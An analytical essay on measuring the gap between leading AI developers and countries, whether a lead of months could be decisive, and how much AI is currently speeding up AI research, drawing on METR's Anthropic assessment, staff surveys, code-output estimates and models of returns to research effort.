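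Spending per task also differs between models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored its 65 at the maximum effort setting, which cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task. OpenAI's models gave the best score for the money at most price levels, so a customer with a modest budget might well conclude that OpenAI was ahead. In July, Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at 4 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To account for such differences, CAISI caps how much text each model can process on some tests. This makes the comparison fairer but may hide what a leading model could do with a government's budget.

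A developer may lead in some fields and trail in others. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' robotics and 3D design tests but lost on physics and factual knowledge. Astra also came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, though *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as poor at software engineering.

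The differences were larger for Kimi K3. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes that test AI for their governments report that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 separate tasks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20. A strategy that depends on a lead in hacking or AI research needs a measurement in that field, because a general index averages out such differences.

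### Compute, talent and secrets

The inputs to AI development are a second measure of the gap, and they can change before test scores do. If a country loses access to chips this year, the effect on its models may not appear until next year. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. EconoTimes reported that limits on computing could delay the Chinese company Z.ai's next model from November into 2027. Such a delay would be visible before any new test score.

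Compute is a poor guide to current capability. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index with about 1% as much training compute. Followers can apparently need far less compute because they build on what others have learned. Compute matters more for what a developer can do next, because it limits how many experiments the developer can run and how many copies of its AI it can use. It is also getting harder to track from outside, and Epoch AI's data from May 2026 has no training-compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

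Talent is harder to count. Scaling01 thinks American companies have more talent, compute and data, but finds that Chinese companies have improved faster on Artificial Analysis' index since about autumn 2025. Departures may be more informative than headcount, because a researcher who joins a rival takes skill and secrets with them.

A lead lasts only if its owner can keep those secrets. Spies helped the Soviet Union shorten the American nuclear lead, as *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes. AI developers can also learn from a rival's model just by using it, through distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for countermeasures, and nobody outside the companies knows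 how much distillation helps. If the committee is right, the current gap partly reflects how quickly rivals can copy, and it should widen if American companies manage to stop them. If the gap stayed the same after a successful crackdown, that would be good evidence that Chinese developers can keep up by themselves.

### What happens when the leader speeds up

A gap in months can stay the same or shrink while the leader pulls far ahead in capability. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when AI doubles the leader's pace of research. The table shows where the two developers stand a year later, depending on what happens to the rival. An "old-pace month" is the amount of progress developers made in one month before the doubling.

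| After 12 months | Rival keeps its old pace | Rival follows the same path 3 months later | Rival doubles its pace at the same moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's progress beyond the rival's starting point | 27 old-pace months | 27 | 27 |
| Rival's progress | 12 old-pace months | 21 | 24 |
| Gap in capability | 15 old-pace months | 6 | 3 |
| Gap in ECI points | 17.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Months since the leader passed the rival's current level | 7.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
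| Months until the rival reaches the leader's current level | 15 | 3 | 1.5 |

If the rival keeps its old pace, the gap grows from three old-pace months to 15. The usual backward-looking measure would show only 7.5 months, because the leader made that progress at double speed. If the rival instead follows the same path three months later, the capability gap doubles to six old-pace months over the first three months and then stays there, while the calendar gap remains three months throughout.

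Evidence from mid-2026 is mixed on which case is closest. In Scaling01's ECI trend lines, Anthropic gained 25 points a year, while OpenAI and Moonshot each gained about 14, which resembles a leader speeding up alone. But Anthropic's rate drops to 18 without an estimated score for Claude Mythos Preview. On Artificial Analysis' index, Anthropic and OpenAI were on nearly the same path, and Chinese models were catching up quickly enough to pass American ones in late 2027. The difference in pace between developers is therefore a better signpost than the gap itself, but measuring it well requires several scores from each company, preferably including scores for unreleased models.

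### How large a lead would be decisive

In his influential 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated how large a lead would be decisive. He argued against the view that a gradual takeoff would leave no project far enough ahead to dominate. He accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Since industrialization, he argued, a 30-year lead in technology has plausibly been enough to overpower a rival, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough during takeoff. Technology companies often have leads of that size, and he thought a leader could maintain one by keeping its ideas secret.

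In a 2021 review of the essay, Kokotajlo withdrew the last step because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. He compared two developers that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart, as in the table's second case. If most new ideas are public, the gap in time shrinks, and the table's third case is the extreme version of this. Kokotajlo still stood by his estimate of how large a lead would be decisive, and by his claim that leads of that size are common.

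The correction is weaker if most of the speed-up comes from AI that the leader uses only internally, because that AI doesn't speed up the rival. Public scores can't show whether this is happening, since it depends partly on what the leader keeps secret.

Kokotajlo treats a lead as decisive if it equals about 30 years of technological progress at the old pace. An eight-month lead would then be decisive only if technology moved 45 times faster than it used to, and a three-month lead only if it moved 120 times faster. A doubling in the pace of AI research is far below either figure. Pimpale's series on decisive advantage gives some support to the 30-year benchmark, because he expects the first decisive weapon to be something people already foresee that would otherwise have arrived in 20 to 50 years. Neither Kokotajlo nor Pimpale has measured how large a technological lead one country would need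 to overpower another, so these numbers are best treated as rough orders of magnitude.

Some scholars doubt that any realistic AI lead would be decisive against a nuclear power. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with much better AI couldn't rely on destroying an opponent's whole arsenal in a first strike. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. On this view, an AI lead could bring enormous economic and conventional military advantages and still not make it safe to invade a nuclear power.

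Fearon's argument applies most strongly to a single, total strike, and less to a leader that gains influence gradually, through trade or by undermining a rival's politics. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, adds that states act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so one that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent might still attack. An exaggerated estimate of the gap could therefore be dangerous even if no lead would be decisive.

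## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

By Kokotajlo's yardstick, a lead of a few months becomes decisive only when technology moves dozens of times faster than it used to. No AI company reports anything close to that, but Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI is speeding up their own research. Two quantities describe the effect, and it is easy to confuse them:

- progress speed-up, which is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to research;
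- researcher uplift, which is how many times faster human researchers would have to work to match what they now achieve with AI.

Uplift is normally larger than the resulting speedup in progress, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster researchers do not supply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, guesses that doubling the pace of progress now takes an uplift of around ten. A company could therefore truthfully announce that AI makes its staff three times as productive even if its models were improving only slightly faster than before.

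The five measures below are ordered from the most indirect (what AI can do on a test) to the most direct (how fast a company's models are improving).

### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, then gives the same tasks to models. It plots each model's success rate against the human times and finds the task length at which the rate falls to half. In early 2025 that length was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time. A year later it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

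METR's time horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests for this kind of change using the logarithm of the horizon, so that steady doubling makes a straight line and faster doubling bends it upward. Moving from seven months to four makes the line 1.75 times as steep. This speed-up should not all be credited to AI, because the trend may have begun to bend in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to contribute much to research.

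The recent readings are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress even at the faster pace. The model was near the limit of what the test could measure, and few tasks were long enough to show where it would start to fail. Human times for the longest tasks are uncertain too. In its January update to the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

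In November, METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. This is partly because training and tests both work best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The ability to choose a research direction is harder to train and to grade.

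METR tried to measure some aspects of models' judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR's staff rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar." Two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

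Even a perfectly measured time horizon would show how much AI could contribute to research rather than how much it does. A model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks saves a researcher a lot of time if its failures are obvious, but perhaps none if someone has to redo the work to find them.

### Staff surveys

A more direct method is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. When Anthropic asked its staff in March 2026 how many times AI had multiplied their output, the median answer was 4. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 times from internal models. METR's 2026 survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers found an average of around 2.

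The best reason to distrust these numbers is a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025. Open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Because the assignment was random, the slowdown can't be explained by developers saving AI for their hardest tasks.

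The developers in the trial had overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, the reported 4x speedup would really be about 2.7x, and the 12x would be 8x. Nobody knows whether the error carries over. Kwa attributes part of it to inexperience with AI tools, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with them. The trial also had only 16 developers and tested tools from early 2025.

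METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the start of a larger trial with about 40 developers. The results suggest that newer tools do make developers faster, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) treats the size of the effect as unreliable because of selection. Participants must accept random assignment, which may bar them from using AI. As the tools improve, developers become less willing to accept this, particularly on the tasks where AI would save them the most work. The trial therefore misses the largest gains and probably underestimates the average. Trials like this are the best way to check the surveys, but they stopped giving reliable estimates at about the time AI became useful enough for the check to matter.

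Surveys can also be badly designed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. A survey with questions only about whether AI can replace a researcher would not detect that acceleration.

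Repeating the same survey could still be useful. If people exaggerate by about the same amount each time, the bias cancels out of the change between surveys. Anthropic's rise from 4 to 12 can't be interpreted this way because one figure comes from a formal survey and the other from informal reports.

### Output counts

Companies can also count what their researchers produce. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged, on average, eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Merged code has been accepted into a company's shared programs. An eightfold increase in code does not mean research is eight times faster, because researchers also read, think, discuss and wait for experiments.

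Kwa worked out what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift. He warns that the assumptions are his own and that others at METR disagree. He starts from the simplest formula that economists use for an output with two inputs, known as Cobb-Douglas:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and does nothing for the other work, then:

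researcher uplift = M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The formula assumes a particular degree to which code can substitute for other work, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula that lets this degree, called the elasticity of substitution, vary from 0 upward. At 0, extra code adds almost nothing without more of everything else. The higher the value, the more easily extra code can make up for less of the other work.

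| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because the eightfold count already reflects how researchers have rearranged their time. If extra code has little value, they shift to other work, so only an enormous increase in coding speed could have produced eight times as much code, and that increase frees a lot of time. If extra code is valuable, they code nearly all day, and a fourfold increase in speed is enough. The first row is implausible, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time on code. The answer is this stable partly by luck, because the effect of substitution nearly cancels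 when output has risen about 7.4-fold. With a thirtyfold count, we could estimate the uplift less precisely.

The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa fixes at 0.5 because that is roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. In the Cobb-Douglas version, a β of 0.3 gives an uplift of 1.9 and a β of 0.7 gives 4.3. The uplift exceeds 2 only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding, which Anthropic could presumably check in its own records.

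The count itself may also be inflated. Kwa considers several ways this could happen:

- AI may speed up trivial code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66.
- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 cuts the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.
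- People may write code they would never have bothered with before. At METR, they have made a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redone a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check.
- Writing code with AI may simply be fun, so that people do more of it than research needs.

He doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code, and it more than tripled in the next two quarters. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. AI might help with other work too, and a modest gain of 1.3 there would raise the basic estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

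A public programming contest avoids the problem of counting lines of code, because a computer times the result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same eight chips. METR classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than 90 seconds. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. None of these involved a deep new idea, though one agent found that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months, which no human contestant had noticed.

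Four records are too few to show that AI's ideas are shallower than people's, and these four look much like recent human entries. The list also omits failed attempts and the cost of running the agents. Still, the list is one of the few output measures that an outsider can check line by line, and AI's share of future records would be easy to track.

### The share of research tasks that AI completes

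Companies can measure AI's contribution to research more directly by recording what happens when staff hand a task to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On Anthropic's own measure, AI's share of research tasks has risen from 1% to 26%. Each company chose its own tasks and standards of completion, so OpenAI's higher figure does not show that it is ahead.

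An average of this kind can hide a bottleneck. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of tasks in writing code to serve finished models. If writing serving code is what delays a project, success at monitoring may not help it finish sooner.

Taken at face value, the 46% figure implies at most a modest speed-up. If the delegated tasks were typical of all research and needed no checking, people would have 54% of the work left and could do research about 1.9 times as fast. The tasks are unlikely to be typical, since staff presumably delegate those they can describe clearly and think AI might manage.

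That choice is the main flaw in the measure. The percentage can rise because agents have improved or because staff have learned what not to ask of them. It can also stall while agents improve, if staff respond by delegating harder work. Limiting tasks to two to four hours reduces this problem, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. To check, a company could give AI a random sample of all its research tasks each quarter, including those that nobody would choose to delegate.

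OpenAI's figures suggest that time horizons on real tasks are a quarter or less of those on METR's tests. A model from early 2026 could complete half of METR's tasks that take a person 12 hours. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents completed just under half of the real tasks that take its own staff two to four hours. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI noted that its models do worse on real assignments than on METR's original tests, and people disagree about why. Real tasks may be vaguer, or depend on knowledge that a newcomer would lack.

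Wishful thinking is less likely to inflate figures for how much staff spend on AI. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, but the chips running agents can't be used for customers or experiments. The company therefore evidently thinks the agents are worth a lot, though spending doesn't measure how much they speed up research.

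### The slope of a capability index

The most direct measure is how much faster the models are improving, regardless of how the research gets done. An analyst plots a company's best scores on a capability index against time, fits one line to the period before AI contributed much and another to the recent period, and divides the recent slope by the earlier one. The result is the progress speed-up, whatever its cause.

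METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough public study of how much AI has sped up any company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the study worked. METR's staff were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data.

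Anthropic gave METR unusual but limited access. It showed METR scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or the unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

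METR concluded that, for well-specified tasks, the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models had probably doubled compared with a baseline period that ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3. The published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the estimate depends a good deal on how one analyzes that evidence.

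| Analysis of AECI scores | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, before METR's data on internal models | about 1.7 |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's scores for its earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparing it with them would understate its progress. The first explanation supports the lower number and the second supports the higher one. The published data are not enough to tell which is right.

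The shape of the curve is also in dispute. Anthropic's scores jumped with Claude Mythos Preview, and one large jump can make a fitted line steeper even if the pace is the same before and after it. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that this is all that happened. The unreleased models make that harder to believe because they continue the steeper line. The pseudonymous commentator dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump fits well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its earlier level, which leaves a sizable speed-up even after allowing for the jump.

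The slope of any such index measures the rate of progress only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. That is doubtful here because Anthropic's models score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks in the index. The index also includes only tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how far the speed-up extends to messier work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

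A steeper slope could have causes other than AI, such as larger training runs or a better training method. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses how uncertain this is. It also thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 if the total speed-up is 1.9, or by about 1.3 if it is 1.4.

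Nobody at METR thinks AI is running the research by itself. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life."

Kwa's code calculation provides a rough cross-check. He uses AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much labor and computing power each contribute to research, and finds that an uplift of 2.83 would make research about 1.8 times as fast. Faster research speeds up software progress but not the growth of training compute, so on Cotra's assumptions about the weight of each, overall progress would be 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. This is within the range METR would not find surprising, but below its main estimate. The uplift may have grown between the spring, when Anthropic counted the code, and October, or some of the steeper slope may be unrelated to AI's help.

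A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running thread, makes a good case for the second possibility. The best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers. Only OpenAI's models showed that acceleration. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that this may be the same improvement in training, arriving a year later. Nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time. If agents had caused a further speed-up, one might expect the industry's best scores to be rising four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has doubled its pace only once.

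Davidson (2026) takes a middle position in *Updates from METR report*. He accepts that AI has greatly increased the labor available for research, but thinks progress sped up partly because models became easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning.

METR may well have evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, but outsiders cannot see it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Publishing all of it might therefore narrow the dispute but not settle it.

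The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, and White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She said the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, and declined to give it to the committee. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

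Anthropic's agreement is weak confirmation, because the company has reasons both to report rapid progress and to avoid reporting it. It had recently sold shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress. But a finding of rapid progress also brings a company closer to the limits in its own safety policy, and METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR has incentives too, and disclosed that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

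### Whether the companies differ or their measures do

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

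By contrast, in an interview published a few weeks later, on November 29, Google DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported his comments.

Kavukcuoglu and the October report could both be right. Progress has sped up if it is faster than in the past, while AI is a "major factor" if progress would be much slower without it. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a lab might need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace. AI's contribution could also have grown in the weeks between the two statements. Where they conflict, the October report deserves more weight because it refers to a measured trend and Kavukcuoglu's interview doesn't.

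The companies may really differ. Anthropic might use AI more effectively, or do more of the kind of work AI does well. That would fit the July trend lines, which showed Anthropic's ECI scores rising faster than OpenAI's, though much of that gap depended on an estimated score for one unreleased model.

But a difference in baselines could produce much of the same contrast. Suppose two hypothetical companies each doubled their pace once, for the same reason, one in September 2024 and the other in October 2025. An analyst compares each company's latest year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, as METR did for Anthropic. The later company shows a speed-up of 2, while the earlier one shows only about 1.2, because it had already been moving at double speed for 13 of the 19 months in the baseline. If the baseline began in October 2024, the earlier company would show no speed-up, and its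 index would appear to rise at a steady rate.

The indexes also differ because each company decides which benchmarks to include and which unreleased models to count. METR's estimate for a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on such choices, so a reading of 1.9 at one company and "no significant speed-up" at another is not strong evidence of a real difference. The explanations are hard to compare too. Google credited its one result above the trend to computing power, while METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation at Anthropic. Google has not opened data of this kind to a comparable review.

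An outside evaluator could settle much of this by scoring all three companies' models, released and unreleased, on the same private tasks and measuring each company's pace against the same two baselines, one from before reasoning models and one from after. If nostalgebraist is right, each company's pace should have doubled once, at different dates, and Anthropic's line should now stay straight. If AI's help is the main cause and keeps growing, Anthropic's line should bend upward again without a new training method to explain it, and the lines of the companies that rely most on AI should bend first.

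## Judging whether the speed-up will feed on itself

A company whose models improve twice as fast as before may or may not be at the start of a fast takeoff. Suppose its capability index normally rises 14 points a year and has just risen 28. There are three possible explanations:

- a one-time rise, for example because an unusually large training run added 14 points to an ordinary year;
- a steady faster pace, for example because of a better training method;
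- the start of compounding growth, in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner.

In the second year, the index would gain 14 points in the first case, 28 in the second and perhaps 56 in the third. The first year's reading is the same in all three, so telling them apart by the index means waiting for the second year and losing a year of warning. Analysts have therefore tried to work out how strong the feedback loop is and what could stop it.

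### The uplift that a doubling implies

Cotra's guess that a doubled pace takes an uplift of around ten starts from METR's estimate for Anthropic. Her measure of capability is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Researchers improve only the algorithms. If software supplies a share s of normal progress, and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, then:

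progress speed-up = (1 − s) + s × software speed-up

If software supplies a share s of normal progress, it has to advance 1 + 1/s times as fast as before for overall progress to double. That is 3 times as fast if software supplies half of normal progress, and 2.5 times if it supplies two-thirds.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so software progress depends on the square root of each. If compute for experiments doesn't increase, researcher uplift must be the square of the software speed-up, or between 6.25 and 9.

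She raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Doubling the pace of progress uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, but the human workforce grows no faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising or progress would slow again.

A tenfold uplift is a very strong claim. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even a fourfold uplift would make AI as useful to Anthropic as if its staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings. Quadrupling the staff would achieve less, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

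The result depends heavily on how much of the speed-up AI caused and on how much labor matters. The table applies Cotra's method to other assumptions, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. The lower end of each range is the result if software supplies two-thirds of normal progress, and the upper end is the result if it supplies half.

| Progress speed-up caused by AI | Software speed-up needed | Uplift needed if labor and experiment compute matter equally | Uplift needed if labor has a one-third weight |
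|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 | 16 to 27 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 | 9 to 14 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 | 3 to 4 |

Cotra notes that her estimate of ten is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. But if AI caused a speed-up of only 1.3, which is possible on METR's lower estimates, an uplift of two or three would be enough. That is about what Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output.

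Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. Better models should speed up researchers further, which should bring the next models sooner. The resulting extrapolation, which she calls naive, implies superintelligence within a year.

### Returns to research effort

Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further improvement takes more work to find. Whether the loop compounds depends on which effect is stronger, and the returns to research effort, r, measure this. The value of r is 1 if doubling research effort eventually doubles the quality of AI software, and 2 if it quadruples the quality.

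Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model from the economics of innovation. It has two parameters: λ is how strongly extra effort raises the rate of discovery, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. They assume that AI does all the research, and that doubling software quality doubles the effective number of AI researchers a company can run on the same chips. Then:

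growth rate of software quality ∝ (software quality)^(λ − β), and r = λ / β

If r is above 1, every improvement makes the next one come faster. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and below 1 it slows.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI produced the best-known estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1. The other two intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

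Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute about 3.7-fold and training efficiency about threefold. With a weight of two-thirds on compute and one-third on labor, these figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold, so the choice of measure can determine whether r exceeds it.

Chan and colleagues work out how fast progress could accelerate if the paper-based estimates are right. They average the estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

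The calculation starts only once AI does all the research. It also assumes that r stays constant and that shortages of experiment compute and data never slow the work. The compute assumption is especially important. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, λ effectively halves to 0.70. Each doubling then takes 24% longer than the last, and nine doublings take about nine years.

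Cotra's equal weights therefore make today's uplift look very large, but they also put all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1 when compute is fixed. Ho and Whitfill themselves give compute a weight of two-thirds, which means r would have to exceed 3 for software alone to sustain acceleration. They conclude that allowing for compute brings all their estimates below 1.

An r below 1 would not guarantee a slow takeoff. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers, assuming such AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Replacing them with AI equivalent to millions of researchers could produce a burst of very fast progress, even if it later faded, and r does not measure how big that burst would be.

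### Four possible brakes

Diminishing returns are already part of r, but estimates of r could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill's counts of papers leave out ideas that spread between fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique heavily inspired by work in computer vision. Including academic research, where effort has probably grown more slowly, would raise r. But some apparent software gains may have depended on the growth in computing power over the same period. If so, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips.

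This brake is limiting progress if researcher uplift and experiment compute both rise for several quarters but software improves no faster. Checking this requires data that only the companies have, on how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Outsiders can only roughly estimate software progress from released models. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

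The supply of chips for experiments is probably the most important constraint to watch, because it makes the largest difference to the forecasts. Chan and colleagues report that the limited evidence rules out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. It is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but small tests can also miss good ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where it helped little. Its value became clear only as models grew.

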